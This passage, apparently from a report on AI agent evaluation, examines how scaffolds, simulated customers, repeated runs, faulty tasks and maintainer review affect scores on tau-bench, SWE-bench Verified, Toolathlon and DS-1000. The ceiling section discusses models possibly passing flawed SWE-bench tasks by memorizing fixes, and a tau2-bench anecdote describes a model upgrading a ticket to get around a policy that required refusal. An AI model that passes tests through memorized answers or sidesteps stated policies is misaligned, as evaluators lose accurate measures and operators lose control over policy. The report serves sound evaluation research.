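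Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, repeated the comparison with newer Claude models. They used all four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, on the same 15 retail tasks:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in tool calls | 73.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Built-in tool calls with worked examples | 73.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
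| Act | 66.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| ReAct | 53.3% | 46.7% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o's range of 26.7 points amounts to four of the 15 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues repeated Claude Sonnet 4.6's run with built-in tool calls, without changing the set-up, its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%. ReAct came last for all three models, which is better evidence against it than any single gap. But this contradicts Yao and colleagues' finding that ReAct beats Act, and 15 tasks are too few to settle the question.

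The interface used to access a model can also affect its score. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench through the company's own interface than through the standard one, according to Epoch AI. This is likely because some interfaces drop the model's earlier reasoning between turns. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI saw gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

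Some apparent scaffold effects are grading errors. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard lists 11 combinations of model and reasoning effort twice, once with a scaffold written for tau-bench and once with the Princeton group's own scaffold, Generalist. The two scores differ by 20 points on average. For example, o4-mini at high effort scored 56% with the tau-bench scaffold and 18% with Generalist.

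*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traced much of this gap to how conversations ended. Tau-bench calculates the reward only when a conversation formally ends, and Generalist often stopped without triggering this. The software therefore graded only about half of Generalist's conversations and recorded the rest as failures. The Princeton group reproduced the error and added a notice to the leaderboard.

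If the ungraded conversations had succeeded as often as the graded ones, o4-mini's 18% would have been about 36%. That is still 20 points below its score in the other scaffold, but the ungraded conversations may have succeeded more or less often, so the size of the scaffold effect is unclear.

The turn limit also varies between evaluators, from 30 agent actions to no limit. Their set-ups differ in other ways too, so the published scores don't show how much the limit matters.

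### Who plays the customer

In tau-bench, the evaluator also has to choose a model for the customer. Yao and colleagues tested four ways of prompting the customer, with GPT-4o as the agent on the airline tasks:

| How the customer writes each message | Agent's score |
|---|---|
| Writes it directly | 36.7% |
| Reasons first | 30.0% |
| Proposes messages until a checking model accepts one | 39.3% |
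| Revises the message until a checking model accepts it | 40.6% |

The same agent's score varied by more than ten points across the rows. A difference that large could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

Changing the model that plays the customer has a similar or larger effect. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and found that the agent's success rate was nearly nine points higher when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer than when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The newer model may be better at playing a customer, or may have seen the tasks in training.

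The largest difference comes from *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes how to train an open model and tests it on tau2-bench. GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0% in retail when Claude Sonnet 4 played the customer and 80.7% when Claude Sonnet 5 did. All four agents tested scored highest with Sonnet 5 in all three domains. The ranking of the agents changed much less than their scores, and in telecom it didn't change at all. Comparisons between models are therefore safer than the scores themselves, as long as the same model plays the customer for every agent.

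*UserProxyBench* (2026) tested a GPT-5.5 agent with several models playing the customer, and the agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. A higher score doesn't mean the customer was more realistic. The customers' most common fault was revealing information too early, which hardly affected the agent's score. They strayed from the goal in their instructions less often, but when they did, the agent's pass rate fell by 51.5 points on average.

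When the simulated customer says too much, the agent doesn't have to ask for the information. The customer failed the paper's check in about a quarter of the conversations that the agent passed. The agent's score alone doesn't show how well the customer behaved. The agent scored 94.7% on telecom with each of two customer models, although one model scored 0.474 for its behaviour and the other 0.737.

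### A safeguard before write actions

Scaffolds can also improve the agent's decisions. Cuadron and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a second model reminds the agent of the rules and asks the customer to confirm before each write action (about one action in six). The safeguard raised scores on the original airline tasks by 4.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 14.0 for Qwen3-Thinking and 17.3 for GPT-5. The retail results ranged from a loss of 0.6 points for GPT-5 to a gain of 7.3 for Qwen3-Thinking. The paper's text reports a retail gain of 3.1 points for GPT-5, but its table shows the 0.6-point loss.

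To separate the parts of the safeguard, Cuadron and colleagues ran Qwen3-Thinking on the repaired tau-bench tasks:

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 58.0% | 66.9% |
| Reminder only | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Confirmation only | 68.7% | 80.5% |
| Both | 78.7% | 77.7% |

On the airline tasks, the reminder and the confirmation each added about ten points, and together about 20. On the retail tasks, either one added about 14 points, and using both added no more. The airline rules are harder to guess, so an agent may benefit more from having them repeated. Every version with a safeguard also shortened the history, so the table doesn't show what the reminder or the confirmation would do with the full history.

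The gain also depended on which model did the checking. Qwen3-Thinking's score on the repaired airline tasks rose by about ten points when it checked its own actions, and by almost 20 when a related model, Qwen3-Instruct, checked them.

SWE-bench Verified has no customer to ask, so only the reminder applied there. In the paper's table, Qwen3-Thinking's score rose from 42.6% to 45.1%, a gain of 2.5 points, but the text gives the gain as about four points. Either gain is small enough to be ordinary variation between runs.

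These runs had a limit of 30 turns, which is low for repairing code. In Liu and Han's experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took more than 100 steps on the longer tasks. The limit probably lowered Qwen3-Thinking's score both with and without the reminder.

### Reasoning effort, tool choice and prompt format

Many models let the user set how much they reason before they act. More reasoning doesn't always help. On Princeton's airline leaderboard, o4-mini scored 56% at high effort and at most 36% at low effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best scores were 56% at its ordinary setting and 52% at high effort. Each of these scores comes from a single run of 50 tasks, so only the difference for o4-mini is large enough to suggest a real effect.

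Li and colleagues saw no gain on Toolathlon from raising GPT-5's reasoning effort. It scored 30.6% at its default setting and 29.0% at high effort, a difference of about five runs in 324. This fits the failures they describe, in which agents overlooked files or stopped too early, because reasoning longer about what an agent has already seen doesn't make up for files it never opened.

The scaffold can also change how much reasoning helps. When Liu and Han turned reasoning off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 45 longer SWE-bench tasks, its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose two or three in the other scaffolds. With so few tasks, the small gains are meaningless, and even the 11-point drop amounts to only about five tasks.

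All the models in Toolathlon's main results used the same scaffold, and there appears to be no published comparison of one model in several scaffolds. Li and colleagues chose the applications for each task in advance, so the agent never had to search all 604 tools. An agent connected to every application a company owns would have a harder job.

For DS-1000, the prompt format is the equivalent of a scaffold. Codex-002 scored 43.3% when it could see the code on both sides of the gap it had to fill, and 39.2% when it saw only the code before it. The later code can help because it shows how the program will use the answer. Letting the model run its code may matter more, and could explain much of the ten-point difference between GPT-5.4's two scores in Borthwick's results.

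### A common scaffold or the best one for each model

Evaluators disagree about which scaffold to use because they want to measure different things. Epoch AI recommends comparing models with a standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent. If every model has the same tools and limits, a difference in score is more likely to come from the model. Adjusting the scaffold for each model also makes it easy to tune the system to the benchmark.

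The same scaffold suits some models better than others. Developers train models with particular tools, and a model may do worse with unfamiliar ones. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models scored higher in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, than in a scaffold with only a command line. Epoch AI tries to reduce this problem by offering editing tools in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's styles.

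The argument for using a tuned scaffold is that people use products rather than bare models. Someone choosing between two coding agents wants to know how each performs as sold. Epoch AI accepts this argument and recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to measure the most that current AI can do. But the result describes the whole system, including its cost, and may not apply to a different system built around the same model.

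*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends comparing models by testing each one in several scaffolds. This is the best way to make the comparison fair, because an advantage that appears in only one scaffold is unlikely to come from the model itself, but it is expensive. Model rankings on the paper's benchmarks were sometimes very similar across scaffolds and sometimes hardly similar at all, so evaluators can't assume that one scaffold is enough.

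Whichever approach they choose, evaluators should publish enough detail for a reader to tell what they tested:

- the version of the benchmark, any tasks they left out, and how they counted runs that never started;
- the exact model, its reasoning effort, and the company and interface through which they ran it;
- the scaffold and its version, including its instructions, its tools and any second model that checks the agent's work;
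- the limits on turns, tokens, time and the length of a response, and what happens when the agent reaches them;
- whether the agent could use the internet or see the project's later history;
- for tau-bench, the model that played the customer and how they prompted it;
- the number of runs, the results of at least one unchanged rerun, and the cost.

Submissions often lack even basic information. Only 61 of the 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions that Liu and colleagues examined had a single usable label for the model.

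## Repeated runs, score histories and ceilings

Two models can also score differently by chance, even with the same scaffold and settings. The four benchmarks have so few tasks that leading models' scores often differ by less than chance alone could produce.

### The standard error of a score

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of all the similar tasks its makers could have written. The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move if they had written different ones. For a model that passes a share p of n unrelated tasks, with one attempt at each, it is:

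standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on tau-bench's 50 airline tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. About 95% of the time, a model's score falls within two standard errors of the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench airline | 50 | 80% | 5.7 points | ±11 points |
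| Toolathlon | 108 | 50% | 4.8 points | ±9 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 80% | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| DS-1000 | 1,000 | 80% | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points |

A benchmark needs four times as many tasks to halve the standard error of its scores. The standard error also shrinks as scores approach 100%. For a model that scores 96% on SWE-bench Verified, it is 0.9 points.

The gap between two models' scores is less certain than either score, because both can vary. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 times that of a single score. Two models near 80% would have to differ by about 16 points on the airline tasks, or five on SWE-bench Verified, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

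The leading models of early 2026 scored much closer together than that. In March, AgentWiki listed four of them between 79.6% and 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. A leaderboard chart described by the programmer Simon Willison shows ten models between 70.0% and 76.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 leads both lists, but GPT-5.2 is third on AgentWiki's, with 80.0%, and tied for fifth on the chart, with 72.8%.

Evaluators can compare two models more precisely by looking at individual tasks. The models usually pass and fail many of the same tasks, and only the tasks where they differ affect the gap between their scores. Suppose model A passes 20 of the 500 tasks that model B fails, and B passes 10 that A fails. A leads by two points, and the standard error of that lead is 1.1 points, compared with 2.5 if evaluators know only the two totals. This calculation requires per-task results, which many score announcements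 omit.

### Related tasks and repeated runs

The formula treats every task as independent, but many tasks are related. The 1,000 DS-1000 problems come from 451 questions. If a model always passed or failed all versions of a question together, the standard error at a score of 80% would be at least 1.9 points instead of 1.3. Nearly half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks come from Django. In tau-bench, two of the airline tasks that Cuadron and colleagues corrected start from the same reservation.

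The formula also combines random variation from the choice of tasks with random variation between the model's attempts at each task. Repeating the runs reduces only the second.

Toolathlon's results make it possible to separate the two. Li and colleagues ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet three times and reported an average score of 38.6%. It passed 51.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@3) and 20.4% all three times (pass^3). Together, these figures imply the following counts:

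| Successful runs out of three | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 3 | 22 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 0 | 52 |

Based on these counts, rerunning the same 108 tasks should typically move the score by about three points, which is consistent with the 2.7-point spread Li and colleagues report. With a different set of 108 tasks, the standard error would be 4.7 points for a single run and 3.9 for the average of three. The "±2.7" beside the score therefore understates the score's uncertainty as a measure of office work in general.

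Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard has one run for each of its 26 entries. The top 13 scores range from 56% to 44%, and each score near the top has a standard error of about seven points. A reader can't tell from these scores alone whether the first agent is better than the thirteenth. Princeton has since paused updates to focus on measuring reliability.

### What an average hides

Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4o repeatedly on tau-bench's retail tasks. It passed more than 60% of them in a single attempt, but its pass^8, the average chance of passing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%.

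GPT-4o's pass^8 would have been only 2% if it had the same 61% chance of passing each task, and 61% if it always passed some tasks and never passed the others. The actual result lies between these figures, so GPT-4o passed some tasks reliably but many others inconsistently.

Li and colleagues' leaderboard, as of March 2026, has newer repeated-run results for the original Toolathlon tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports them for Toolathlon-Verified, the revised tasks that the benchmark's makers released in June 2026.

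| Model | Tasks | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Original | 38.6% | 51.9% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | Original | 35.2% | 54.6% | 16.7% |
| GLM-5 | Original | 39.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 48.8% | 62.0% | 34.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verified | 74.7% | 84.3% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Verified | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Verified | 79.3% | 86.1% | 73.1% |
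| Claude Opus 5 | Verified | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% |

The best model can depend on the measure. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed 59 tasks at least once, compared with 56 for GLM-5, but it passed only 18 every time, compared with 28. The two models might serve equally well for someone who can check the work and try again, but GLM-5 is the better choice for someone who can't. GLM-5 also needed fewer turns, averaging 16.5 per task compared with 43.7.

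Newer models are more consistent. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed all three runs on 39% of the tasks it passed at least once, compared with 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84% for Claude Opus 5. The increase from 55% to 84% may come partly from the revised tasks, since clearer requests and corrected scripts make results depend less on chance. Claude Opus 5 still failed at least once on 29 of the 108 tasks.

For SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic runs Claude Opus 5 five times and reports only the average, 96.0%. The model might fail the same 20 tasks every time or different ones. The difference matters to users because trying again helps only in the second case.

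### How scores have risen since release

The table below tracks the leading scores on each benchmark, though some rows use different versions and scaffolds. The June 2026 figures come from Agentpedia, a reference site, which took them from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

| Benchmark and version | Date | Score | Model and set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000, original | 2022 | 43.3% | Codex-002, without running its code |
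| DS-1000, simplified | 2024 | 59.9% | GPT-4o, on the maintainers' leaderboard |
| DS-1000, 900 problems in AstaBench | November 2026 | 87.3% | Borthwick's agent, which runs its code |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | GPT-4o in Agentless |
| | December 2024 | 55.0% | Leading system on the official leaderboard |
| | August 2025 | 74.9% | Best score at the time, according to OpenAI |
| | February 2026 | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
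| | April 2026 | 93.9% | Claude Mythos Preview, average of five runs |
| | July 2026 | 96.0% | Claude Opus 5, average of five runs |
| | September 2026 | 97.0% | Top model in Vals AI's results, in mini-SWE-agent |
| tau-bench airline, original | June 2024 | 35.2% | GPT-4o with built-in tool calls |
| | 2025 | 63.3% | Qwen3-Thinking with Cuadron and colleagues' safeguard |
| tau2-bench telecom | June 2025 | 34% | GPT-4.1, in the paper that introduced the domain |
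| | 2026 | 99.3% | Claude Opus 4.6, as listed by LLM Stats |
| tau3-bench banking | March 2026 | 25.5% | GPT-5.2, in the paper that introduced the domain |
| | Later in 2026 | 38.1% | Kolibri-1, as listed by LLM Reference |
| Toolathlon, original | October 2025 | 38.6% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the makers' scaffold |
| | March 2026 | 54.6% | GPT-5.4 in the makers' scaffold |
| | June 2026 | 61.7% | Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's figure |
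| Toolathlon-Verified | July 2026 | 80.6% | Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own scaffold |

The jump from 61.7% to 80.6% on Toolathlon is mostly due to the revised tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.9% on the original tasks and 79.9% on the revised ones, a difference of about 22 tasks. A chart that joined the two versions would overstate how much models improved.

The SWE-bench Verified history is also incomplete after February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores and urged other developers to do the same. The later developer-reported scores in the table are all Anthropic's. Scores can differ depending on who runs the test. Anthropic reported 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Agentpedia, while Ma and colleagues measured 85.0%.

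### Scores above the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a model can earn honestly, given the benchmark's flawed tasks. OpenAI's reviewers found serious faults in 82 of SWE-bench Verified's tasks, or 16.4%. If no model could pass these tasks honestly and all the others were sound, the ceiling would be 83.6%.

Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Its page on the benchmark also includes an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors, which would put the ceiling on scores between 90% and 95%.

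The lower ceiling looked plausible in February 2026, when the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 93.9%. Claude Opus 5's score of 96.0% is equivalent to passing 480 tasks. To reach that total, it must pass at least 62 of the 82 tasks that the reviewers considered faulty, even if it passes all 418 others.

One explanation is memorization, since OpenAI found that models could reproduce some of the fixes from memory. The audit may have made this worse. It names the `get_annotation` function that the tests for the Pylint task require, and Claude Opus 5's knowledge cutoff is May 2026, three months after OpenAI published the audit. The audit could help with only a few tasks, because it doesn't describe more than that in detail.

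The models may also guess the missing details. OpenAI accepts that some might think of creating a function like `get_annotation` on their own. But luck alone can't explain how a model passes an average of 62 of 82 tasks over five runs. To do that by guessing, it would have to be good at predicting which names and extra features the developers would choose, which is partly a skill and partly knowledge of these projects.

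The reviewers may also have been too strict, since o3 may have solved some of these tasks occasionally. But strictness is unlikely to explain everything. Even if half of the 82 tasks were fair, raising the ceiling to 91.8%, Claude Opus 5 would still have to pass at least 21 of the 41 unfair ones.

All three probably contribute, but the published scores don't show how much. Real improvement is also part of the rise. Claude Mythos Preview beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 13 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 24 on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI had found less contamination.

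To help separate memory from skill, evaluators could change the names that the hidden tests require but the issue doesn't state, then run each task twice, once with the new names in the issue and once without. A model that had relied on memory or guessing would pass only when it saw the new names.

Until somebody does this, 83.6% is better treated as the point above which scores are hard to interpret than as a true maximum. A higher score may reflect better programming or better knowledge of what these developers did.

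### The narrow range of the airline tasks

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors limited scores on the original tau-bench to about 70% on airline tasks (35 of 50) and 92% on retail tasks (about 106 of 115).

The airline estimate assumes that an honest agent can still pass some tasks with faulty answer keys. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys of 24 airline tasks. If all 24 had been impossible to pass, the ceiling would have been 52%, but the leading agents on Princeton's leaderboard have scored higher.

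An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks, so only 16 tasks separate it from an agent at the 70% ceiling. GPT-5 scored 45.3%, fewer than four tasks above the do-nothing agent. With such a narrow range and a standard error of about seven points, the original airline score can identify a very weak agent but can't rank good ones.

The original scores in the table and in Cuadron and colleagues' experiments are below both ceilings. GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the repaired airline tasks, which is consistent with the 70% estimate because the repairs removed the errors that estimate was based on.

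A strong agent can also lose points by finding a solution that the benchmark's designers missed. Anthropic reported such a case when it released Claude Opus 4.5. In a tau2-bench task, a customer wanted to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the agent was supposed to refuse. The model first upgraded the ticket to another cabin, which meant the change was allowed.

### Ceilings for Toolathlon and DS-1000

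Nobody appears to have published the highest achievable score on Toolathlon, but repeated runs give a rough lower limit for it. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 95 of the 108 revised tasks at least once, so the grading scripts can accept an answer to at least those 95 (88%). The other 13 could be difficult, faulty or a mixture. Anthropic left a few known script errors in place because they affect all models equally, but they lower every score.

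DS-1000's ceiling depends partly on the software installed, which may be why 71 reference solutions failed in *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation*. Lai and colleagues found few grading errors in their own environment, which suggests a ceiling of about 99% when everything runs as intended. The best score, 87.3%, is well below that, but it may be closer to the ceiling in the environment where the agent ran.

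### Which benchmarks still separate leading models

SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the top models. The top three in Vals AI's results are within 0.8 points of each other, or four tasks, which is less than one standard error. The benchmark can still show large differences further down the ranking. In Liu and Han's experiment, for example, models in the same scaffold ranged from 93% to about 72% on the shorter tasks.

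Tau2-bench's telecom domain is even closer to its limit. A score of 99.3% on its 114 tasks means less than one failure per run on average. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first in this domain in June 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*, but the ranking means little because another model already had a nearly perfect score.

Scores on Toolathlon-Verified still have some room to rise, but Anthropic's three best models in July were only 1.3 points apart. Claude Opus 5 passed 261 of 324 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 259 and Claude Mythos 5 passed 257. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 19 fewer runs than Claude Opus 5, which probably reflects a real difference, but the totals alone aren't enough to establish it.

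DS-1000 separates generations of models better than current leaders. In AstaBench's simple agent loop, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are 0.2 points apart, or about two of the 900 problems. Both lead GPT-5 by almost seven points, which is too much to attribute to chance, even allowing for some problems being related to each other.

The banking domain of tau3-bench leaves the most room for leading models' scores to differ, because even the best agents in its paper failed about three-quarters of the tasks. But it has only 97 tasks, so two single-run scores near 38% would have to differ by about 14 points to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. The voice test has 278 tasks, so it can detect smaller differences.

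## Comparisons with maintainers, real customers and everyday work

A benchmark can rank models correctly and still give a poor idea of how useful their work would be. One way to check is to replace part of the test with people. Project maintainers have reviewed SWE-bench Verified patches that had passed the automated grader, and members of the public have replaced the simulated customer in tau-bench.

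### Maintainers review the passing patches

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers, two from Scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote the patches as attempts at 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Going by the counts in METR's appendix, 265 patches had passed the automated grader and 31 had failed.

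The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR also included 47 gold patches that the projects had originally merged.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of these gold patches. METR therefore treats 68% as full marks and divides each model's merge rate by it. The gaps it reports imply roughly these averages for the five models:

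| | Automated grader | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Gold patches | 100% | 68% |
| Models, share of all tasks | 58% | 23% |
| Models, relative to the gold patches | 58% | 33% |

The maintainers would merge about 40% of the AI patches that pass the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. METR concludes that they would reject roughly half of the passing AI patches even after the adjustment, though the averages above give an adjusted rejection rate of about 42%.

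The adjustment is imprecise because it depends on only 47 patches. With a margin of 13 points either way, the true rate for gold patches could be from 55% to 81%. Across that range, the models' passing patches would do about half to three-quarters as well as the human ones.

The gap between the grader and maintainers also varied by project. After the adjustment, it was 18 points for Scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so these differences may come from the individual reviewers. Nobody from Django took part, although almost half of the Verified tasks come from that project.

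METR also estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the grader and 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

### Why the maintainers refused them

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some patches didn't properly fix the reported problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. For example, a patch might repeat 20 lines of code that the project already has in a shared function. It would pass the tests but leave the maintainers with two copies to look after.

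Probably only a tenth to a fifth of passing patches behave incorrectly, so wrong behaviour alone can't explain so many rejections. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Where Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, Claude Opus 4 in many cases produced patches whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than the Anthropic models'.

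METR's *Research Update* (2025) had reported similar results. METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks from two large projects and often found code that worked but lacked tests or proper formatting. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the problem isn't limited to small repairs.

The comparison with gold patches puts the agents at a disadvantage, because the gold patches had already been through review and the agents' patches are first drafts. Nobody told the agents what standards the maintainers would apply, and they had no chance to respond to criticism. OpenAI notes that the issues and pull requests behind these benchmarks often came out of long discussions between people. METR accepts this argument. It doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches, and it expects better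 prompting to solve many of the problems.

METR also made the review easier by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests and by removing leftover debugging files from the patches. But the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and some may have recognised the gold patches.

The result is strong evidence that a SWE-bench Verified score overstates how often these models' first drafts are ready to merge. It is much weaker evidence about current models, because the newest model in the study dates from September 2025 and the leading models now pass more than 96% of the tasks. METR found signs that merge rates were rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a large margin of error, when METR counted only the models that led at their release.

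### Agents' pull requests in real projects

In real projects, people can correct an agent's draft. Hassan (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 567 pull requests developers made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of those needed no further changes. So maintainers merged about 46% of all the pull requests as submitted, close to the 40% in METR's study.

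The similarity may be a coincidence. These developers chose which tasks to give the agent, often documentation, tests or refactoring, and could throw away a bad result before anyone else saw it. But the higher total supports METR's point that a rejected first draft isn't necessarily a failure.

Agents still do worse than people when the same maintainers review both. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared pull requests that aimed to make software faster. In five projects, maintainers merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the human ones. Almost all of the agents' pull requests came from the coding agent Devin.

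The difference in merge rates arose before approval. Once another person had approved a pull request, it was almost as likely to be merged if it came from an agent (95%) as from a person (96%). But many human authors could merge their own work without approval. Of the pull requests that nobody else had approved, 61% of those by humans were merged, compared with 12% of those by agents. In one project, a code deletion was merged under a human author's name, but the same deletion stalled under a bot account.

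Merge rates therefore partly measure how a project treats agents. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests. According to the summary in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), only 35.7% of the rejections happened because the agent failed at the task. Of the merged pull requests, 15.4% needed human help, a much smaller share than in Hassan's sample, so the amount of correction seems to depend heavily on the sample and on what researchers count.

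### Effects on developers' work

Developers who use AI agents don't necessarily get more done, even if the agents can resolve most issues in a benchmark. The first careful experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found that AI slowed developers down. In the study, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. When allowed AI, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. At the time, leading models could solve 40% to 52% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

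A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones. They could use the latest tools, which by then included agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

Two larger studies observed developers without assigning them to use AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed Microsoft engineers who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. It used the output of colleagues who had neither tool to estimate how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier.

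| Study | What it measured | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Time per task | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| METR, from August 2025, returning developers | Time per task | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| METR, from August 2025, new developers | Time per task | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues, January to April 2026 | Merged pull requests | 24% more | 14.5% to 33.7% more |
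| Demirer and colleagues, all generations of tools together | Software releases | 30% more | – |

METR considers its newer figures unreliable and thinks the real speed-up was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others.

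The Microsoft figure has different weaknesses. Engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, so the adopters may have been heading for a busy few months anyway. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked for this by rerunning the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found no effect, as they should have. But counting merged pull requests doesn't show how large the changes were or whether the code was good. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They found a larger gain for GitHub's tool (24.9%) than for Claude Code (11.4%), and acknowledge that their position may have influenced the study. The engineers already had other AI tools, so the 24% is a gain beyond what those provided.

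Demirer and colleagues' results help explain why a large improvement in writing code can have a modest effect on the final product. With all the tools together, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%. The researchers attribute the shrinking effect to the work people still have to do after the code is written, such as reviewing it. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally grew, but total use of new apps did not increase.

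SWE-bench Verified tests an early part of this chain, where somebody has already described the problem and nobody has to review the answer. A ten-point gain could save a lot of coding time and still give reviewers more work. None of these studies shows how to convert benchmark points into hours saved, because the developers chose their own tasks and used a mix of tools.

A benchmark score also doesn't measure how using the model affects the developer's knowledge. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a small web game with GPT-4.1. Some had an agent that edited their code, and others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent built more accurate games but understood their code much less well, which matters if they later have to review or extend it. Students working on an unfamiliar game may not be typical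 of professional developers, though.

### Real people in place of the simulated customer

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all 165 original tau-bench tasks with people playing the customer. The 451 participants, all US residents, read the customer's instruction and chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three people attempted each task. The researchers then ran the same agent and tasks with each of 31 language models playing the customer.

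The people were brief and often blunt. GPT-4o, one of the 31 models, behaved quite differently:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one retail task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a zip code and, if possible, an order number, the person playing the customer typed only the name and zip code, and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". That conversation took eight customer messages. When GPT-4o played the customer, it wrote full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three messages.

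The two also reacted differently to confusion. In an airline task, the person answered a request for confirmation with "No" and then repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip.

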